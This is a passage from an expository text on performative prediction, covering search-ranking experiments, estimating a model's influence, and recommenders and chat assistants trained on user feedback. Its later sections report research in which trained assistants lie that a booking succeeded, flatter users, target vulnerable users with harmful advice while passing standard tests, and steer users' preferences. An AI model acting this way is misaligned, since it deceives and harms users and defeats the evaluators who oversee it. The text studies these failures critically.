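An owner with little power therefore has little to gain from going beyond retraining. But low power is hard to establish, because testing one action shows only that power is at least as large as that action's effect. Some untested action might have a much larger effect.

### An experiment on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the power of search engines without the companies' help. Its browser extension, Powermeter, can rearrange a page of search results before the user sees it. For each Google search, the extension randomly chooses whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the first three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or combine these changes. This takes about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for users to notice. The extension records the position of each click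 but does not store the search or the site visited.

The researchers personally recruited 85 participants, who made 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

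Google's first result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points. Google's power over clicks on that result is therefore at least 0.27, provided that one user's clicks don't affect another's.

Adding advertisements and a shopping box made the effect larger. On pages where Google normally shows such a box, these additions and a one-place drop together reduced clicks on the first result by 66 percent. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own price-comparison service through ranking and display. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues sketch how an investigator could use their estimate in such a case. Suppose a rival site gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google and ranks in the top two for 70 percent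 of those visits. If the average loss of clicks is 53 percent, Google can redirect about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or 30 percent, of the site's traffic.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. If a search engine ranked results by recent clicks, its data would therefore support whichever of these orders it used, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Randomizing the order provided evidence missing from ordinary click records. Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did there, which suggests that Google's order does reflect relevance.

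The participants were a convenience sample, although the Commission's decision reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places. The experiment also measured only how users responded to a single rearranged page. A lasting change in ranking might lead websites to rewrite their pages or go out of business, which would take much longer to observe.

### When past records reveal the influence

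An owner may hope to avoid experiments by studying records it already has. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when this is possible, assuming that predictions affect people's outcomes but not their features. The owner wants to know

M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome of people with features x if the prediction for them were ŷ

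They propose training a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the original prediction, which the owner must have stored.

Usually the records aren't enough to measure a model's influence, because the model gives everyone with the same features the same prediction. Suppose a bank scores applicants' debts as a number x between 0 and 1 and predicts a default rate of 0.2x. If the true rate is 0.1x plus half the prediction, the bank will observe a rate of 0.2x. It would observe the same rate if the true rate were 0.2x regardless of the prediction, or if the true rate equaled the prediction regardless of the applicant's debts. The bank can't find out which explanation is right by making more loans with the same model.

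Adding random noise to the predictions solves the problem. Applicants with equal debts then get different predictions, and comparing their outcomes shows how the predictions influence them. But noise of up to 2 percentage points shows this only for predictions within 2 points of the current ones. Some model owners add noise for other reasons, such as protecting privacy. A lender that did so would be setting interest rates partly at random, however, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lending regulation prevents this.

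Without noise, the bank can still identify the influence if its model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose it predicts 0.2x + 0.1x² and the true default rate is again 0.1x plus half the prediction, or 0.2x + 0.05x². If the bank knows that the direct effect of debts on defaults is linear, the x² term in the true default rate must come from the prediction. Its coefficient is half the one in the prediction, so the feedback coefficient is 0.5. This conclusion depends on the assumption of linearity, because a direct effect of 0.2x + 0.05x² with no influence would produce the same records.

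The model's owner can also measure its influence when predictions take only a few possible values, by comparing people just on either side of a cutoff, as the Wisconsin study did. If the owner can assume that a prediction has the same effect on everyone, the estimate also applies to people far from the cutoff.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census records with simulated feedback. When one of the conditions held, models that used the stored prediction as an input stayed accurate after a new predictor replaced the old one. When none held, adding the stored prediction increased the errors. They recommend relying on such estimates only for small updates, because estimates for larger updates depend more heavily on the assumptions.

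### Local search

An owner can also look for a better model by deploying small variations of the current one and moving towards those with lower losses. This captures a part of the slope that retraining ignores. If p(z; θ) is the probability density of data point z when model θ is in use, the slope of the performative risk is

E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

The first term is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, which the owner can calculate. The second is the effect of the change in the data, which depends on the unknown distribution map. The owner can deploy variations of the model to estimate the sum of the two terms without knowing the map.

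In the earlier coin example, the chance of heads is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, retraining settles on θ = 0.25, and the optimal model is θ = 1/3. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.25 and tests a model on either side, deploying 0.2 and then 0.3. The losses are 0.194 and 0.184, so the slope is about −0.01/0.1 = −0.1, and raising θ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.5, the next models are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.328. But the forecaster would need about 3,900 flips under each variation to bring the standard error of the first comparison down to half the difference, and later comparisons would need more because the differences are smaller.

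A model with more parameters has more directions to try. Miller and colleagues report that, for a model with d parameters, generic methods of this kind need on the order of d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest loss. For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is about a million samples, ignoring constants.

Local search is sure to reach the optimum only if the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues' convexity guarantee, described earlier, requires an influence ratio ρ of at most 1/2 and a condition on mixtures of two models' data, which they call mixture dominance. The performative risk then has curvature of at least γ − 2εβ.

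For some kinds of response, the performative risk is convex no matter how strong the model's influence is. In the example with the outcome 1 + 1.2θ, retraining moved away from the stable model at θ = −5. The performative risk there is ½(1 + 0.2θ)², which is convex and has its minimum at −5. A local search starting from 0 would find a loss of 0.605 at θ = 0.5 and 0.405 at θ = −0.5, so it would move towards −5.

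When the performative risk isn't convex, the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 1/2 + 0.05X + 0.75θX and θ must lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.1θ − 0.5θ²

which is highest at θ = −0.1. A local search that starts at −0.2 moves down to −1/2, where the loss is 0.175, and stops there. At the other end of the range the loss is only 0.075, but the path to it leads uphill first.

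### Estimating how people respond

Model-based methods estimate the distribution map from a few deployments and use it to predict the losses of all other models. Miller and colleagues apply this to data that shift in proportion to the model, so that

z = z₀ + μθ

where z₀ is a data point from the population without any influence and μ is an unknown matrix. The owner deploys a series of models with random parameters and estimates μ by linear regression. Then it deploys θ = 0 to collect examples of z₀. Finally, without deploying anything else, it chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the simulated data z₀ + μ̂θ, where μ̂ is the estimate of μ.

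The model-based method takes about d/Δ samples if the data have roughly as many dimensions as the model, or about 1,000 in the case where local search needed a million. In the simulated lender with weak influence, Miller and colleagues found that a few thousand samples were enough for this method, while local search had not fully converged after a million. With very strong influence (ε = 100), the model-based method was only slightly less accurate, and local search failed even after extensive tuning. But the simulated applicants follow exactly the linear rule that the model-based method assumes.

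Assuming the wrong form can lead the bank to choose a worse prediction. Suppose the bank predicts a default rate of 10 percent and observes 14 percent, then predicts 20 percent and observes 19 percent. A straight line through these points gives a default rate of 9 percent plus half the prediction. Using this line, the bank calculates that predicting zero would minimize squared error on individual loans, with a loss of 0.09. But if the bank charges its lowest interest rate for every prediction of 5 percent or less, the default rate never falls below 11.5 percent. Predicting zero then has a loss of 0.115, and the best prediction is 5 percent, with a loss of 0.106.

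With more loans at 10 and 20 percent, the bank could fit the line more precisely, but it still wouldn't see the floor. It would discover the error after deploying the model it thought was best, when 11.5 percent of borrowers defaulted instead of the predicted 9. It would then need a different form for the response. In a 2024 result summarized by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Lin and Zrnic prove that the excess loss is at most the error from assuming the wrong form plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n with n samples. With little data, a slightly wrong form can still give a better model than a method that assumes much less.

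### Ruling out models without deploying them

After each deployment, a model owner can score every other model on the resulting data, whereas a bandit algorithm learns only the loss of the option it tries. Jagadeesan and colleagues use this data, called performative feedback, to rule out models without deploying them.

Suppose the owner has deployed θ and is considering a candidate φ. In the earlier split of performative risk into learning and steering, the owner can estimate the learning term, Risk(φ, D(θ)), from its samples. The steering term is the change in φ's loss when the data move from D(θ) to D(φ). They move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ in earth mover's distance, and each unit of movement changes the loss by at most L. Therefore

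Risk(φ, D(θ)) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(φ) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) + Lε‖θ − φ‖

If the lower limit for φ is above the upper limit for some other model, φ can't be optimal, so the owner can discard it.

For the coin with ε = 0.2, suppose that θ may range from −1/2 to 1/2, which makes L equal to 1. The forecaster deploys the stable model, 0.25, finds a loss of 0.1875, and scores three other candidates on the same flips:

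| Candidate | Loss on these flips | Largest change from the shift in data | Range for performative risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.1000 | 0.3375 to 0.5375 | Discard |
| 0.333 | 0.1944 | 0.0167 | 0.1778 to 0.2111 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0500 | 0.2000 to 0.3000 | Discard |

If we ignore sampling error, this one deployment rules out every model below 0.05 or above 0.45. The optimal model, 1/3, looks worse than the stable one on these flips, but the forecaster keeps it as a candidate because deploying it could shift the data enough to offset the gap.

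An ordinary bandit algorithm would use only the deployed model's loss, 0.1875. It would have to allow for the direct effect of changing the forecast, which can alter the loss by up to 2 per unit of θ, so its margin would be 2.2 per unit instead of 0.2. The lower limit on the loss at θ = −0.25 would be 0.1875 − 1.1, which is negative and so cannot rule that model out.

The full algorithm works in phases. In each phase it spreads trial models over the remaining candidates, deploys them one at a time and discards what it can after each. It then halves the permitted error and repeats the process with more closely spaced models and more samples. After T deployments, its total excess loss over the optimal model, which is its policy regret, is at most of the order

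√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. Here d is at most the number of parameters, and can be smaller when few models are close to optimal. Without influence, ε is zero and only the √T term remains.

The guarantee weakens quickly as d grows. The second term divided by T shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)). If Lε is 1, this quantity after a million deployments is 0.01 for d = 1 but 0.32 for d = 10, with losses between 0 and 1. No company releases a model a million times, so for a model with many parameters the guarantee has little practical value unless the influence is weak or most candidates are clearly bad.

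The algorithm must also know ε, or an upper limit on it, in advance. If the forecaster assumed ε was 0.05 instead of 0.2, the lower limit for the optimal model would be 0.1944 − 0.0042 = 0.1903. This is above 0.1875, so the forecaster would discard the best model after one deployment without ever trying it.

### Confidence intervals when errors carry over

An owner who works from samples also needs to know how uncertain the resulting model is. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, point out that the usual confidence interval for a retrained model leaves out part of the error. A chance error in one round changes the deployed model, which changes the population that supplies the next round's data. If G(θ) is the exact refit on D(θ), and a hat marks an estimate from samples, the error after the next round is

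θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁ = [θ̂ₜ₊₁ − G(θ̂ₜ)] + [G(θ̂ₜ) − G(θₜ)]

The first bracket is the new sampling error and the second is the error carried over from earlier rounds.

For a bank with feedback coefficient b, each round adds sampling variance v to b² times the previous round's variance, so the variance of the bank's estimate approaches v/(1 − b²). With 400 loans a round and b = 0.5, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 from one round's sampling alone. With b = 0.9, it is more than twice that 1.9 points, and a nominal 95 percent interval that ignores the feedback would contain the stable estimate only about 61 percent of the time.

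Gao and colleagues prove that the combined error is approximately normal after any fixed number of rounds if each round has enough samples. To calculate the size of this error, the owner has to know how sensitive the data are to the model. Estimating that sensitivity involves slightly varying the deployed model, so a valid confidence interval may require a small experiment. In the paper's tests, which included a simulated school intervention, conventional intervals sometimes contained the stable model much less often than their stated confidence level.

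*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to several competing learners and to optimal models calculated from an estimated response. Under its conditions, no other well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples than the paper's. The method tolerates a slightly wrong form for the response, but a precise estimate can still be wrong. The bank that overlooked the interest-rate floor, for example, would become more and more confident in the wrong prediction.

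### Experimenting on the people a model affects

The main objection to searching for a better model is that the owner has to deploy models on people to learn how to influence them. A bank using the random models in Miller and colleagues' first stage would set interest rates by arbitrary formulas. Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm may deploy a model it has already ruled out if the data would help judge nearby models. Regret counts only the owner's loss, so a bank could keep its regret low while its trials pushed borrowers into default. The owner may also misuse what it learns. Hardt and colleagues warn that a platform could raise engagement by recommending addictive content.

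One alternative is to settle for a stable model. Gao and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the owner doesn't have to model people's responses, and a stable model is close to optimal when its influence is mild. The argument is good when influence is weak, but retraining also tries out models on people. When the bank refitted its estimate from 10 percent to 18, its borrowers' default rate rose from 14 percent to 18. Nobody had to approve that as an experiment, and the bank kept no comparison group that would have shown the harm.

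Another reply is to restrict which models the owner may try. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing methods of constrained exploration from other areas of machine learning, and Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang's advice to make only small updates has a similar effect. But limiting the size of each step doesn't limit the total change. In the riskier group of borrowers described earlier, where 40 percent would default without influence, every increase in the predicted rate lowers the bank's squared error. A bank could raise its prediction from 80 percent to 100 percent one point at a time, causing more defaults with each step. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the default rate itself, or the bank has to include borrowers' welfare in its loss.

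Small randomized trials with consent are the most practical option where people can easily leave. Powermeter's participants consented and could remove the extension at any time. A test on Bing that featured in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because it made the results noticeably worse, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale. They randomly assigned users of Facebook, X and Reddit to one of five alternative ranking algorithms or a control group. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The freedom to leave protects participants, but those who stay may respond differently from those who left. A small trial also doesn't measure how producers would respond to a site-wide change, as in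 the earlier example of the documentary front page.

Borrowers can't leave a loan so easily, but a bank can choose a trial that is unlikely to hurt them. Suppose it charges one random group its usual interest rate, based on a predicted default risk of 18 percent, and charges another the lower rate for a predicted risk of 10 percent. With about 2,700 borrowers in each group, the standard error of the difference in default rates would be 1 percentage point. The expected difference is 4 points, so the trial would show that the bank's own charges cause defaults, and about 108 fewer people would default in the lower-rate group. The bank would lose some interest income, and borrowers in the other group would pay more than they might have. The bank can run this trial because it has good reason to expect that a lower rate won't harm anyone, but a hospital that doesn't know whether a treatment helps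 or hurts can't choose a trial this way.

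## Users whose preferences shift with the system they rate

A trial can also change its participants. Someone who has watched short clips for a year may respond to a front page of documentaries differently from someone who never saw the clips. The basic distribution map, which depends only on the current model, can't represent this difference.

### Populations with a memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. Under this map, the new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model:

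dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of loan applicants who can change their finances by only a limited amount each round, starting from where the last round left them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* mentions music platforms, where a listener's taste today depends on years of earlier recommendations.

Brown and colleagues limit the effects of the past and of the model with one number. The map is ε-jointly sensitive if, for all distributions d and d′ and all models θ and φ,

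W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; φ)) ≤ εW(d, d′) + ε‖θ − φ‖

When ε is below 1 and the owner keeps one model in place, the effect of the population's earlier state fades, and the population settles on a distribution that depends only on that model. A distribution and a model form a stable pair if keeping the model in place leaves the distribution unchanged and refitting on that distribution returns the same model.

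Retraining converges to the only stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

To see why, take two populations and the model deployed on each. After one round, the gap between the populations is at most ε times the sum of the old population gap and the old model gap. As in the original proof, the gap between the refitted models is at most β/γ times the gap between the new populations. The sum of the two new gaps is therefore at most ε(1 + β/γ) times the sum of the old ones.

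In terms of the influence ratio, the condition is ε + ρ < 1, which is stricter than the original theorem's ρ < 1. Brown and colleagues use an outcome of 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome, to show that the stricter condition is necessary. Under squared error, the refitted model equals the latest outcome, so θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 2εθₜ. With ε = 0.6, the model goes from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64 and keeps growing, whereas it would settle at 2.5 if the population had no memory.

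Memory can also stabilize retraining. Suppose half the population reacts to the new model in each round and the rest stay as they were. In the earlier example with the outcome 1 + bθ and b = −1.2, retraining swung more widely each round. Now each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so retraining settles almost at once. With b = 0.5, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so retraining converges more slowly. The half that stays the same in each round has the same effect as older data in the training set.

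Brown and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants learn about a new model at different speeds. They made three copies of the credit records used in the 2020 simulation and treated each copy as a group of applicants. One group reacted to the current model, another to the previous model and the last to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more predictions of no default than the slowest. When the lender waited for all three groups to catch up before retraining, the difference was 2.09 percent. In both cases the difference disappeared as the model settled, but applicants who had already paid a higher rate would not be refunded.

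When people's responses have memory, it is natural to judge a model by its long-run loss, meaning its loss once people have finished adjusting to it. The upper bound on the distance between a stable model and an optimal one becomes 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), which at ε = 0.9 is ten times the bound without memory. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to check whether people follow a fixed transition map, or how sensitive that map is.

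### A taste that doesn't move back

Suppose a video site describes each video by a number, and each user has a taste on the same scale. Watching an item a moves the user's taste u a fraction k of the way towards it:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + k(aₜ − uₜ)

The site then retrains and shows the item that matches the new taste. If k is 0.5 and the site first shows item 1 to a user whose taste is 0, the taste moves to 0.5. The retrained site shows item 0.5, which matches exactly. After that, the prediction error stays at zero and the user's taste never returns to 0.

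The convergence theorem does not quite cover this example, because the new taste gives weight 1 − k to the old taste and weight k to the item, and these weights add up to 1. Every taste forms a stable pair with the item that matches it, so nothing in retraining favours the original taste over any other.

The outcome is different if something outside the site also pulls the taste back. Suppose that friends, school or habit reduce it by 10 percent of its old value in each round. The table compares the retrained site with one that keeps showing item 1:

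| Taste after round | Retrained, no pull | Retrained, 10% pull | Item fixed at 1, no pull | Item fixed at 1, 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |

Retraining helps in both cases, because the site stops pushing as soon as the user's taste has moved. But only the outside pull, which corresponds to Hardt's stable signal, brings the taste back to 0. The site can't detect such a pull from current ratings until the taste starts to drift, and it can never learn from them where the taste began. To learn the starting point, it needs a record from before the first recommendation or a comparison group that never saw item 1.

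### When it pays to change users

Nothing in the taste example rewards the site for moving anyone. That changes if some tastes are more profitable than others and the site counts future rewards. Let the reward in each round be

1 + u − (a − u)²

so that the site earns more from users with high tastes and loses by showing them items that don't match. Items range from 0 to 1, k is again 0.5 and there is no outside pull. A site that maximizes only the immediate reward always shows a = u. The user's taste stays at 0, and the site earns 1 per round.

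A site that plans ahead can make one push c in the first round and match the user's taste afterwards. It loses c² in the first round and gains 0.5c in every later round. Over two rounds, the best push is 0.25, which raises the total from 2 to 2.06. Over five rounds, the best push is 1. The site then earns nothing in the first round and 1.5 in each of the other four, for a total of 6 instead of 5. All three cases have the same users and reward formula and differ only in the number of rounds the site counts.

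Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, were early to study the incentive to change users. They point out that a system that predicts clicks can improve its predictions by steering its users as well as by learning about them. They call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve performance but the training method gives the learner no way to discover that. Training on the immediate response normally hides this incentive.

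Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show how easily a developer can accidentally reveal a learner's incentive to make its future predictions easier. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, that prediction gets worse, but the other number loses all its randomness in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With large populations, the learners often made one prediction worse and the other easier. Each learner was still trained on its immediate error, but the selection between learners favoured those that had made their own later predictions easier.

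A short-sighted objective doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour, even without such selection. In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one, so an agent trained only on the current reward should defect. Yet in three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method, produced agents that cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. Such an agent tends to repeat its last action, so it often cooperates just after cooperating, when rewards are high. Q-learning then attributes the high reward to the new action, although it came from the previous one.

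Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. In 20 trials, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, so a check of weaker ones would have missed it. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it causes, largely solved the problem in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

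These environments are artificial, and the researchers designed them so that users' preferences could shift. Still, many companies do something similar to population-based training. A company that tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is selecting over a longer period than any version was trained on.

### Preference shifts in a simulated recommender

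Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders with short and long horizons on simulated users. These users' preferences drift towards whatever is convenient to prefer, given what they expect the site to offer. This rule comes from an economic theory in which people choose their preferences. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly than other users, which makes them easier to engage.

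A site would score well on measured engagement even if it replaced a user's preferences entirely, so engagement can't reveal a problem here. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the items that users chose against the preferences those users had at the start and the preferences they would have developed under a recommender that picked items at random. They call changes under the random recommender "natural" shifts.

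| Total value of the chosen items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards one region of preferences. Its items had slightly negative value under the users' initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction but less far. Adding the other two scores to the training objective, as a penalty on unusual shifts, reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent but restored most of the value measured by those scores.

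A real site can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users on 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices. Using only this model, they could still tell which recommenders shifted preferences the most, but they underestimated the damage. For a long-horizon recommender trained in the learned model without the penalty, the model estimated that the three scores added up to 7.17, while the true sum was 3.36. They chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, so the table shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure how common it is on real platforms.

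A short horizon isn't a reliable remedy either, and no single horizon removes every incentive to influence users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates three effects of lengthening the horizon. A longer horizon makes slow forms of influence possible and gives the system time to make up any reward it lost by influencing someone, but it also lets the system account for harm that appears later. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks at first but later makes users distrust the site. A site that optimizes only for today's clicks will always choose clickbait, and avoiding this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

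### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of AI assistants face the same choice when they train on users' ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

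OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. After initial training, the company improves its models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

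Before release, evaluations on fixed sets of prompts looked fine, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured success partly by the same ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release based on testers' judgement even when the trial results look good.

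This evidence comes from a real product with a very large number of users, but the company's own account includes no measurements of the model's sycophancy and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't show that the update changed what users wanted. Their ratings may never have matched their interests, in which case the company measured the wrong outcome and the new model only made the mismatch matter more.

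In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But users who have come to depend on an assistant's approval may also report high satisfaction for a long time, and training on those reports would reward the system for encouraging the dependence.

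### Assistants that learn whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation to study how far training on ratings could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that its developer had trained to avoid harm. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the ratings and deployed it to the simulated users again. The simulation covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 starting points.

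Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users gave poor ratings if the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy sessions, it learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, because they rewarded encouragement. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

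Not every user in the therapy sessions would realistically reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the assistant learned to recognize them from background details and gave bad advice only to them. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would find two with such users on average, and none about 13 percent of the time. The assistant trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

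The remedies that developers might try first worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, hardly reduced the harm in the therapy sessions but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by mentioning the weather at the destination.

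In most of these conversations, the assistant exploits users' ratings without changing the users. The exception is a setting in which users ask whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks and push users to try it. This setting is the closest of the four to the taste example because the assistant changes the person who gives the next rating. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

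The result also held for several larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. No real users took part in the study, partly because exposing them to such a model would be unethical. Whether the results carry over depends on whether some real users reward harmful answers, and a small minority is enough. Paid raters offer some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and so can't tailor its behaviour to them.

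### Feedback from different audiences

User feedback can also make models diverge without changing anyone's mind, if different people choose different models. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a loop in which people choose assistants partly by their politics, each assistant learns from its own users' feedback, and the resulting differences influence which assistant people choose next.

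In an experiment on how people choose an AI assistant, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. By the paper's count, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

For the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues used survey data to generate artificial ratings. They trained two copies of the same model, one on ratings from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans and the other on the reverse. Then they asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. They repeated this five times for each of three models:

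| Model | Questions answered differently by the two copies |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of these differences are due to chance in training, and the study had no pairs trained on identical audiences to measure how many. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the audience had an effect. In all five runs for each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. For a given model, chance alone would produce this result only once in 32 times. The size of the effect also depended on how hard the researchers trained the models. With a gentler setting, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on less than 4 percent of questions.

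More feedback widened the gap between the copies even though their audiences' opinions stayed the same. In a smaller version of Qwen, raising the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 50 increased the share of differing answers from 20.6 to 32.9 percent. Pooling feedback narrowed the gap. The copies differed on 31.9 percent of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9 percent when half of the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8 percent when all of it did. These are single runs, but the decline is large and steady.

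The only evidence of what happens when choice and training interact over many rounds comes from another simulation, in which the models attracted politically distinct audiences and moved further apart. Nobody has yet observed the whole loop among real users. The 90 to 10 split was a deliberate stress test, not an estimate of how divided the audiences of today's assistants are. A company could also give each side what it wants with a single model. When Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral on balanced feedback that stated each user's party, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions.

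### When preferences and output move together

The taste example had one user and a site that simply matched the user's taste. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a generative model that produces a mixture of outputs. In each round, users see K candidates and pick one, with a better chance for candidates that fit their preferences. The company trains the next model on the picks. Users' preferences w then move a fraction k towards the average features of the new model's output:

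wₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)wₜ + k × (average features of the output)

The rule is the same as for the user's taste, but the result is more extreme. Users tend to pick whatever they already like slightly more, so its share grows, which makes them like it even more.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of picture, A and B, in equal shares. Users choose between two pictures at a time and start with a slight preference for A, w = 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Shown one of each, they pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ʷ), which is 55 percent at the start. With k = 0.5, A makes up 93 percent of the output after ten rounds, compared with 73 percent if preferences stayed fixed at 0.1. If users had started with a slight preference for B, B would have taken over in the same way.

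Wei and colleagues prove that the model and its users can lock in on any single kind of output, provided that no other kind has the same features. The theorem applies only when that kind already makes up more than three quarters of the output and users' preferences are close to it. The paper describes the winner as whatever has an initial advantage, which is a much weaker condition. The theorem doesn't cover smaller advantages, like the one in the example.

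If half of the training data in each round comes from a fixed reference set with equal numbers of A and B, both the output and the users' preferences return to an even split. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the system ends in the same state wherever it starts. Their proof relies on a bound so cautious that it would require more than 99 percent of the data in this example to come from the reference set, although half is enough. The company still has to choose what goes in the reference set, and that choice largely determines what users end up preferring.

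The paper tests its theory on small image and text generators. It assumes that their output changes people's preferences, and relies on other researchers' experiments to support this. In one experiment, people who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted their opinions on the topic.

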